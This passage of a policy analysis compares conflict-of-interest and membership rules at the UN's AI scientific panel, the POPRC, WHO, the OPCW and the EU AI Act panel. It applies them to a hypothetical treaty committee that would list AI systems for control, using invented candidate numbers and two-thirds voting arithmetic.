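The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the first global scientific body devoted to AI, and it had to draw its members from this same small pool of experts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel that August, gives it 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and write a yearly report. They may not recommend particular policies, and military uses of AI are outside their mandate. The panel does not list anything for control, so companies have less to gain from influencing it than from influencing the POPRC.

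Scientists could apply to join the UN's AI panel without a government nomination. The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* about the panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General then recommended a single list of 40 names, taking account of expertise, geography, gender and any nominations by governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre.

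This procedure resembles WHO's selection of the ECDD more than the POPRC's designation by governments, except that the General Assembly had to approve the result. It did so by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States objected to the panel's existence and, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, also to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members. About 2,600 people applied for 40 places, so unsuccessful candidates and their governments could reasonably wonder how the reviewers had made the final selection.

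Ukraine supported the panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Digital Watch does not name the expert. The only member listed under Russia is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. If Ukraine meant him, its concern could have been about the bank's interests, the state's or both, which are hard to separate because the state controls the bank. Because the Assembly voted on the appointments together, Ukraine could speak and abstain but had no simple way to contest one name.

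### Members with company posts

Neznamov is one of six members with a current post at a sizeable company that develops or sells AI. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the others:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese of Salesforce
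- Román Orús, co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing.

Tuka Alhanai is also a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé runs a company that advises governments. Including them brings the total to eight of the 40 members. The total depends on which ties count, since several professors have co-founded companies and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business. The short biographies do not cover shares, consultancies or research grants, so they cannot show how many of the other members have financial ties.

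In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies and doubts whether the panel can stay free of the industry's influence. Oweke formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that governments argued over how independent the panel should be from them. Developing countries wanted some role in guiding it, which richer ones opposed. Governments largely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but they adopted a resolution that lets company employees serve.

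It is unclear what the panel gained in return. No biography mentions a current post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse's laboratory in Kenya works with governments and charities, and that experience is valuable but probably has little to do with training Microsoft's largest models. Nickel's research on the alignment and governance of frontier AI is closer to the subject. But a company employee who knows about an unreleased model may not be free to tell the other 39 members. Appointing people from companies gives a committee their general experience, which can be considerable, but not necessarily the companies' information.

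### Disclosure without a procedure

Governments strengthened the disclosure rule while negotiating the resolution. A draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The next draft from the United Nations (2025) required disclosure but dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived". The final resolution still requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, both with their nomination and for as long as they serve.

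The duty is broad, but the resolution does not specify who reads the declarations, what counts as serious or when a member must stay out of a discussion. WHO has detailed guidance on all three points, and the POPRC has at least a procedure for conflicts over a single chemical. The resolution leaves the UN panel to settle its own working methods, so the members, several of whom work for AI companies, must write the rules that will apply to them. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on fuller rules and chose a vague text, much as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW Board.

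The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and critics questioned the panel's independence within days. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted published declarations for each member and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal. They also proposed pooling donations so that no government's money could be linked to a particular piece of work.

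Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended such a panel, so she was hardly hostile to the idea. The request for published declarations is also modest by the standards of other bodies, since the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database. The UN says in its FAQ that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, but this does not address the demand for publication. Readers may know that Barral works for Google DeepMind, but they cannot find out whether she stepped aside when the panel discussed the company's models, or whether anyone thought she should.

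The same critics pointed out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. One of their examples is the report's estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR introduced this kind of measurement, so the evidence need not come from a developer, although METR does need access to developers' models. The panel could not easily have avoided such sources, because its mandate is to assess existing research and it has no laboratory or power to demand data. But it could have labelled the source of each important result and explained how much weight it gave to companies' own tests.

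Tucker and colleagues also suspected that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflected the interests of some prominent members. That would be a bias rather than a conflict of interest, such as a job at Meta. The panel presented its report as a "broad consensus" and noted that members were not expected to endorse every point. The critics wanted the report to state who disagreed about what. ECDD members can attach a separate opinion, and a similar option on the UN panel would let readers see whether the company employees on it tended to take the same side.

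The UN's own interests could affect the panel through its secretariat. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to use expertise from across the UN system. The office's head nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN approves the findings. Tucker and colleagues would still like a firm separation from the office because it has its own policy aims.

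### The OPCW's working group on AI

The UN panel is not allowed to examine military uses of AI, so other bodies have to consider whether AI could help someone make a chemical weapon. The OPCW Board's temporary working group on AI covers part of this question. The Board's rules allow company employees to take part, so an engineer from a frontier developer could do so, but this does not mean that the Director-General has appointed one.

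The group also differs from a listing committee in that it cannot propose an AI model for control, because the OPCW regulates chemicals. An AI company may still have an interest in how the OPCW describes the dangers of the company's models.

### The EU's stricter rule

The European Union chose differently for the scientific panel that helps enforce its 2024 AI Act. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must file a public declaration of interests. The Commission's AI Office must manage possible conflicts. In 2025, the Commission advertised for 60 experts, most of them from Europe, to serve renewable two-year terms.

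The six UN panel members with posts at sizeable AI companies would almost certainly be ineligible. Alhanai might be too, depending on whether her firm provides AI systems or only advice. However, a requirement of independence from providers may still allow some ties to them. A professor with a research grant from a developer is not its employee, so someone would have to judge whether the grant made the professor dependent on it. The published declaration lets outsiders question that judgment, which they cannot do at the UN panel or the POPRC.

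The EU panel also comes closer than the others to the work of a listing committee. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU or is powerful enough to count as a model with systemic risk, the law's most heavily regulated class. The Commission may then designate the model as such, and its provider has to test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can also act without an alert and need not follow one, so the panel cannot delay a designation the way a few POPRC members can delay a chemical's listing.

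The strict membership rule would do much more harm if it also cut experts off from the companies' evidence. The AI Act partly avoids this. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if it is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, and the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The POPRC has no comparable way to obtain an unpublished study from a manufacturer. If the Commission agrees to ask for it, an expert who doesn't work for a developer may see material that a company employee on the UN panel would have to keep confidential.

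## Applying the comparison to an AI listing committee

The EU's panel advises one regulator under one law. No treaty yet controls particular AI systems or training methods, and no international committee advises governments on which to list. Several groups have proposed treaties that would need such advice.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition of states that would restrict research contributing to frontier AI but still allow safe systems with narrow purposes. Somebody would have to decide which research to restrict. According to the paper, the political will for a full agreement does not exist today, and transparency measures could come first. *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It's online draft treaty would let the technical secretariat of a new agency change specific definitions with a majority vote of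 the agency's Executive Council. Under *Article IV*, the agency could obtain copies of a model during its training.

Other proposals would rely on different experts. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a scientific commission to advise a political council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and a co-author, recommends a treaty that would pause AI development if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. Many of those institutes belong to governments, so the main concern about conflicts of interest would be the experts' ties to their employers.

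The most detailed ideas about membership come from the debate over the UN's AI panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed barring current employees of companies and governments, and well-paid consultants to either, from the panel's main expert committee. It would have allowed former employees. Tucker and colleagues asked for public declarations and a standing committee on conflicts. The UN panel cannot list anything, so applying these ideas to a listing committee involves some guesswork.

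| Design choice | Existing proposal or practice | Inference from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff take part without a vote | IARC's invited specialists; an industry council proposed by Morse and colleagues | Using either for a committee that lists AI systems |
| Former staff wait and sell their shares | – | The whole idea, based on the four-year period in the POPRC's and WHO's forms |
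| Public, itemised declarations | Tucker and colleagues, for the UN's AI panel | Including free computing and access to models |
| A secretariat with testers and legal access to models | The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It | Having the testers serve a separate expert committee |
| Limits for each company and country | The UN's AI panel, with two members per nationality or affiliation | Counting shares, grants and free computing as ties |

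### One hundred invented candidates

Suppose an AI treaty copied the rules of each older committee in turn, and its organisers had found 100 qualified people. These numbers are invented and do not estimate the real field:

- 40 work for frontier developers.
- 15 used to work for one and still own more than $5,000 of its shares. Nine of them left within the past four years.
- 15 are academics whose laboratories have a research grant from a developer.
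- 10 are academics who have no such grant but receive free computing worth $20,000 a year from a developer.
- 20 have no such ties, although eight of these work for government institutes that test AI models.

All 100 would have to fill in a form under the POPRC's and WHO's rules. The OPCW has no form, so its members would decide for themselves what to disclose.

| Candidates | Number | Anything to declare at the POPRC? | At WHO? | At the OPCW? |
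|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current developer staff | 40 | Yes | Yes, with amounts | Yes |
| Former staff with shares | 15 | Yes | Yes, with amounts | Unclear |
| Academics with grants | 15 | Yes | Yes, with amounts | Probably |
| Academics with free computing | 10 | Probably | Yes, with amounts | Probably |
| Government scientists | 8 | Only under the open question | Probably | Unclear |
| Everyone else | 12 | No | No | No |

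Free computing is a borderline case at the POPRC. The Stockholm Convention's form covers "payment or other support" from a company, but all its examples are of money, such as grants and fellowships. A professor could argue that computing doesn't count, though the form's advice to declare anything doubtful suggests declaring it.

None of the POPRC's 80 or so candidates with company ties would be automatically ineligible. Governments would decide whom to designate, subject to confirmation by the Conference of the Parties. No one would be required to tell them the value of the free computing a professor received.

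Regional seat limits would probably keep out more developer staff than the conflict-of-interest rules would. *SC-1/7*, the Stockholm Convention decision that set up the POPRC, places the United States in a group of Western states with seven seats and China in an Asian and Pacific group with eight. If an AI treaty let each chosen government designate one expert, as the Conference did for the first POPRC, the two countries that are home to most leading developers would have at most two seats between them. Other governments could still designate people who work for American or Chinese companies.

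SC-1/7 also lets the Committee invite up to 30 outside experts, including people from industry, who cannot vote. The Committee decides whether an invited expert's conflict is too serious, but it cannot make that decision about its own members, who can vote.

As many as 88 of the 100 would have something to declare at WHO, because its form also covers pay from a government body with an interest in the subject. WHO expressly asks about stock options, equipment and facilities. It also counts a research institution as a commercial entity if much of its funding comes from companies with an interest in the subject, so a non-profit AI laboratory funded mainly by a developer's donations could not present itself as independent.

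WHO staff would almost certainly keep the 40 current employees out of the decision, but could still hear them as advisers or industry spokespeople. The other cases would depend on their judgement. Because WHO wants most members to have no disclosed interest that could create a conflict, a committee of 31 would need at least 16 members without one. The 20 candidates without company ties would be enough, but if WHO decided that the eight government scientists among them also had a conflict, only 12 would remain, and the committee could have at most 23 members.

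Staff could avoid shrinking the committee by deciding that some academics' grants were insignificant. They might feel justified, because the availability of other experts is a factor in WHO's balancing test. The test is therefore likely to be most lenient where companies employ or fund most of the experts. That is sensible if the alternative is an ignorant committee, but it would weaken the protection where companies had the most influence.

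The OPCW's rules name chemical companies as a source of members, so an AI version would presumably name developers. All 40 employees could serve if states nominated them and the Director-General chose them. They would have to disclose their jobs, and the Director-General could then ask them to give up either the job or the committee seat. But asking this of every employee would defeat the purpose of making them eligible. The former staff might disclose nothing, because owning shares is not obviously an "activity", though colleagues who knew of the shares might feel bound to report them.

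### What eleven votes can do

A committee of 31 with roughly the same mix as the pool would have 12 current developer employees, five former employees with shares, eight academics with company support and six people with no such ties. Under the POPRC's two-thirds rule, 11 of the 31 votes can block a recommendation, so the 12 current employees could block any recommendation if they voted together.

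Committee members employed by AI companies might not vote together, since their companies would be competitors and some members might support controls on their own employer's systems. But a treaty's designers can more easily predict how many votes a group will have than how its members will vote.

Barring the employees without replacing them would leave 19 voters and reduce the blocking minority to seven. The five former employees and two of the academics could then block a decision.

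| Members who vote yes or no | Votes needed | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 11 |
| 29 | 20 | 10 |
| 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 19 | 13 | 7 |

These figures assume that abstentions do not count. The Stockholm Convention defines "Parties present and voting" this way for votes among governments, according to the text on Likumi.lv, a Latvian legal website. When someone abstains or stands aside, the minority needed to block a decision gets smaller or stays the same.

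Under a two-thirds rule, a recommendation passes only if it has at least two votes in favour for every vote against, so removing one opponent helps it as much as adding two supporters. Suppose members would vote 21 to 10 to list a model, but two supporters own shares in a rival company that would benefit. If both stand aside, the recommendation fails by one vote, 19 to 10. Suppose instead that the vote would be 20 to 11, which is too few to pass, and two opponents own shares in the model's developer. If both stand aside, the recommendation passes 20 to 9, with no vote to spare.

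Whoever rules on conflicts could therefore decide a close vote. An AI committee could reduce the temptation to use recusals this way by settling them before anyone had argued for or against a listing. The POPRC's closed session before each meeting is a good model. Naming substitutes in advance for recused members would also help, because the number of voters would stay the same.

The ECDD and the OPCW Board avoid this problem because they record disagreements instead of voting on them. But many recusals could still prevent a valid discussion at WHO, because its rules require two-thirds of a committee's members to be present. If 11 of 31 members left the room, only 20 would remain, one fewer than the rule requires on a plain reading.

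An AI committee could likewise send its majority and minority opinions to governments without a vote. No group of members could then block a listing, but governments that wanted to avoid controls could more easily choose the opinion that suited them. They can do something similar with the POPRC's advice, since SC-1/7 requires its recommendations to include any dissenting views. However, the POPRC can make a recommendation only if a large enough majority supports it.

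### A listing that helps a competitor

A treaty ban on a pesticide usually hurts all of its manufacturers. A few companies compete at the frontier of AI, and how a treaty affects each of them depends on what it lists. If it lists one developer's model, rivals may gain customers. If it restricts a training method that every company uses, all of them may lose. A limit on the most capable systems might hurt the leading company most and give the others time to catch up.

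A tie to a company could therefore make an expert too keen on a listing as well as too reluctant. The POPRC's form already requires experts to declare ties to competitors. But if those ties also required recusal, an AI expert with shares in any frontier developer might have to stand aside on almost every item. The organisers would do better to choose somebody who could take part.

The US drug committees suggest a possible exception, because members with ties to both a drug's maker and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. An academic with small grants from four rival AI developers might likewise have little reason to favour any one of them when the committee reviews a single model. But if the committee were considering a limit on a method that all four use, the grants would give the academic a reason to oppose it. An AI committee would therefore have to judge ties separately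 for each item on its agenda, as the POPRC does for each chemical.

Competitors could also learn each other's secrets through the committee. WHO asks experts whether taking part would give them access to a competitor's confidential information, and treats a clear financial benefit from this as a conflict in itself. It also asks them how they would deal with it, and an engineer who reads a rival company's account of how it trained a model could hardly give a convincing answer.

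### Governments with a favourite company

India owned an endosulfan factory, which made its interest easy to identify. A government's interest in an AI developer may be less visible. The government may tax the company, buy its models for the armed forces, subsidise its data centres or regard it as a national champion. None of this would appear on a POPRC member's declaration unless the member mentioned it under the open question.

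Host governments can also act against their own companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide and reversed the order after 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. An American official on an AI committee might have found it hard to assess those models independently that month, whether their department supported or opposed the order.

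An expert can also depend on a host country in ordinary ways. The OPCW's working group on AI met in Shanghai in June 2025, and one of its members, Tongning Wu, belonged to the two Chinese organisations that hosted the meeting (OPCW, 2025). Under the rules, such groups normally meet in The Hague. The arrangement was not secret, and the group may have learned a good deal from visiting an AI centre. But if a listing committee were about to review a Chinese model, some governments would object to a Chinese organisation hosting it, and China would presumably object to an American host.

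An AI treaty could extend the disclosure rule suggested by the endosulfan case by requiring governments with an expert on the committee to declare large contracts and subsidies as well as ownership. The United States and China would have to file long declarations, and the rule would miss informal favours, but it would still give other members something to check.

### What former staff may not be able to say

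Former employees may bring a committee inside knowledge while no longer working for the company, but an agreement with it may forbid them to describe its training data, methods or an unreleased model. Some agreements may also restrict criticism. Former employees could then repeat what the company had published and say little about the rest, and other members might take their silence for agreement.

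WHO's provision for experts who cannot reveal the details of an interest is the closest to a rule on technical facts that an expert knows but cannot share. However, it covers only the expert's own interests. The OPCW makes Board members sign secrecy agreements with the organisation, which protect what they learn there but do not release them from confidentiality promises to a former employer.

An AI committee could ask every candidate whether an agreement limits what they may tell it, and publish the answers as yes or no. A stronger measure would require governments to make such agreements unenforceable when a former employee answers the committee's questions in a closed session. Companies would object that their secrets could reach competitors through other members. The treaty could meet much of that objection by having former employees speak to the secretariat's technical staff, who would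 check the information and tell members only what they needed to know.

### Company staff without a vote

Making the 40 developer employees non-voting specialists would let the committee use their experience without giving them a blocking minority. There are several models for this besides IARC's. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, can invite experts for particular agenda items. These experts have fewer duties than members but must declare any specific interest at the meeting. Morse and colleagues suggest an industry council with representatives of both large and small companies. It would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. If its members were unanimous, it could also add footnotes to the UN panel's main report.

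The committee would give up some of its experts' attention in return. A specialist who attends for one afternoon is less likely to notice a weak argument on page 80 of a draft than a member who has worked on the draft for a year. The specialist's employer may also limit what they say. Oweke notes that some of the American technology companies with employees on the UN's AI panel have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

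Company staff could still influence members through discussion, as IARC's invited specialists can. The OPCW's working group on AI thanked its outside speakers and called their perspectives "the primary foundation" for its recommendations (OPCW, 2026). The speakers were not members of the group, and the OPCW requires only members to disclose their interests.

This is a good reason to make specialists declare their interests and to publish who supplied which evidence. It is a weaker reason to give them votes, because under a two-thirds rule a vote lets them block a recommendation even if they have persuaded no one. A committee can also invite a rival company's engineer to respond, which is easier in AI than in a field where every manufacturer has the same interest.

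The number of specialists matters as well. The POPRC can invite up to 30 experts, nearly as many as its 31 members, and on an AI committee with the same limit, most of those experts might come from developers. Morse and colleagues would allow at most three people with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20 experts. The same proportion would allow about five or six on a committee of 31.

### Waiting periods and the sale of shares

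The 15 former employees in the pool have financial and personal ties to their old companies. Selling their shares would remove the financial ties. A waiting period would give friendships and loyalties some time to fade, and would make it harder for a company to move an employee onto the committee by having them resign first.

Because the field moves so fast, the waiting period would exclude people with current technical knowledge. If it matched the four years on the POPRC's and WHO's forms, a committee appointed in December 2026 could accept only people who had left their companies by December 2022, about when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Six of the 15 would qualify, and their knowledge of frontier training would be badly out of date. They would still know how such companies make decisions, which might be useful to the committee.

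A better compromise might be to require a one-year wait and the sale of shares before the first meeting. People who had left more recently could still give evidence as specialists. A year is probably too short to change anyone's loyalties, but it would at least separate the committee's current agenda from projects the person had just worked on. Members should also have to wait before joining a developer after their term, because hoping for a job can influence someone as much as having held one. The POPRC's form covers job negotiations, but not jobs that someone only hopes to get.

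Requiring members to sell their shares may seem unfair to people who took part of their pay in shares, especially if they left because they disagreed with the company. They may also be unable to sell, since a privately held company can restrict who buys its shares. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much, because the owner would still know which company's shares the trust held. A treaty could provide for partial compensation, but it would be simpler to let people who cannot or will not sell serve without a vote. If they kept their shares and had a vote, they could vote on a decision that changed the value of their own savings.

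Morse and colleagues were more permissive about former staff. They would have excluded people with "significant indirect ties" to industry, but they explained that phrase in terms of current jobs and consultancies and did not mention shares. Under their rule, all 15 former employees might qualify immediately, while the eight government scientists would not.

### Declaring computing and access to models

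A conflict-of-interest form that covered only money would omit free computing and early access to models, two favours that developers can give researchers. Free computing can matter more to an AI laboratory than a cash grant of the same value, because some experiments are impossible without it. Early access costs the developer almost nothing but may lead to an important paper. The developer can withdraw either favour from a researcher who annoys it.

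An AI committee could require members to publish these details for the past four years:

- the company that gave the support
- whether the support was money, computing credits or special access to a model
- its approximate value, at the price other customers pay
- whether the company could withdraw it at will or approve what the researcher published.

Members would have to declare early or unusually deep access even if it were free, but not an ordinary paid account, because anyone can buy one.

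Publication would let outsiders spot omissions, and WHO already invites them to do so before some meetings. It would also reduce privacy somewhat and probably lead some good candidates to refuse. Companies might object too, because revealing that a professor had tested an unreleased model would tell rivals that the model existed. The committee could keep the model's name confidential until its release and publish only that the developer had given the professor special access.

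The more serious difficulty is that publishing the declarations may change nothing. If 80 of 100 experts have company ties, readers could soon get used to seeing them, and members might feel that disclosure had dealt with the problem. WHO warns its staff that disclosure makes others aware of a conflict but does not remove it. The declarations should therefore go to a standing conflicts committee that can order a recusal, as Tucker and colleagues propose for the UN panel. Drawing that committee's members from the same pool would raise the same questions, but they could be judges or auditors, since they would not need to know how to train a model.

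### Testers with a legal right to see the models

Most of the earlier choices involve a trade-off between independence and knowledge. A secretariat with its own testers could ease that trade-off. If those testers could examine an unreleased model, the committee would have less need for members who had worked on it and could set stricter rules on who votes.

Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the new agency could monitor declared training runs, request checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. It would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Unlike METR, it would not need a developer's consent.

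Such a secretariat would be expensive because it would have to compete with developers for staff and buy a lot of computing power. Governments would also have to pass laws that made companies cooperate. A theft from the secretariat's offices could be disastrous. The OPCW's secrecy agreements would be worth copying, as would its rule that only staff with specific clearance may support meetings that discuss confidential information.

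A host government might refuse to let foreign officials see its companies' most valuable models. No membership rule can overcome that refusal, which may be the main reason no such treaty exists. But a compromise on access could let testers examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy, as OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants without taking them over. Using teams from several countries would make it harder for one government to use the inspections to spy on another's industry.

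The secretariat's staff would also need conflict-of-interest rules, because many would come from developers and might hope to go back. If the secretariat also proposed what to control, as it could under the draft treaty's procedure for changing definitions, companies would try to influence its staff instead of the committee's members. It would be safer for one group to test the models and another to decide what to recommend, even if this made the process slower.

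### Limits for each company and country

A limit of two members per affiliation, like the one for the UN's AI panel, would stop one company from filling an AI listing committee, but it would work poorly if it counted only employers. A professor with a large grant from a developer, a former employee with shares in it and a current employee could all serve together, because only the current employee would count toward the developer's limit. The limit should cover anybody with a substantial tie to the company.

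Even then, two members for each company might be too many. If five developers each had two, ten members would have ties to the industry, one short of a blocking minority when all 31 vote. A sixth developer would bring the total to 12, enough to block a decision. Ten would also be enough if two of the other members abstained. The committee would therefore also need a limit on the total number of members with industry ties, perhaps six or seven.

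Companies might complain that it was unfair to count grant recipients toward the total, since supporting academic research would then use up one of the few available places. They could avoid this by giving money or computing to a common fund that independent scientists distributed, so that a researcher did not depend on any one donor. The fund would not be perfectly neutral, because researchers would still know which industry paid for it.

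Limits on the number of members from each country are harder to settle. A limit of one or two would prevent American and Chinese experts from dominating the committee, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the most. Both governments might also decide that it was not worth joining a treaty that gave them so little influence over the science, and if they stayed out, the treaty's controls would miss most of the leading developers.

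Those governments could have more weight in the political body that makes the final decision. Morse and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the UN, with leading AI countries sitting on a council of governments above the experts. The United States or China could then oppose a listing openly for economic or military reasons, as India eventually did over endosulfan, without needing enough experts on the committee to block the recommendation.
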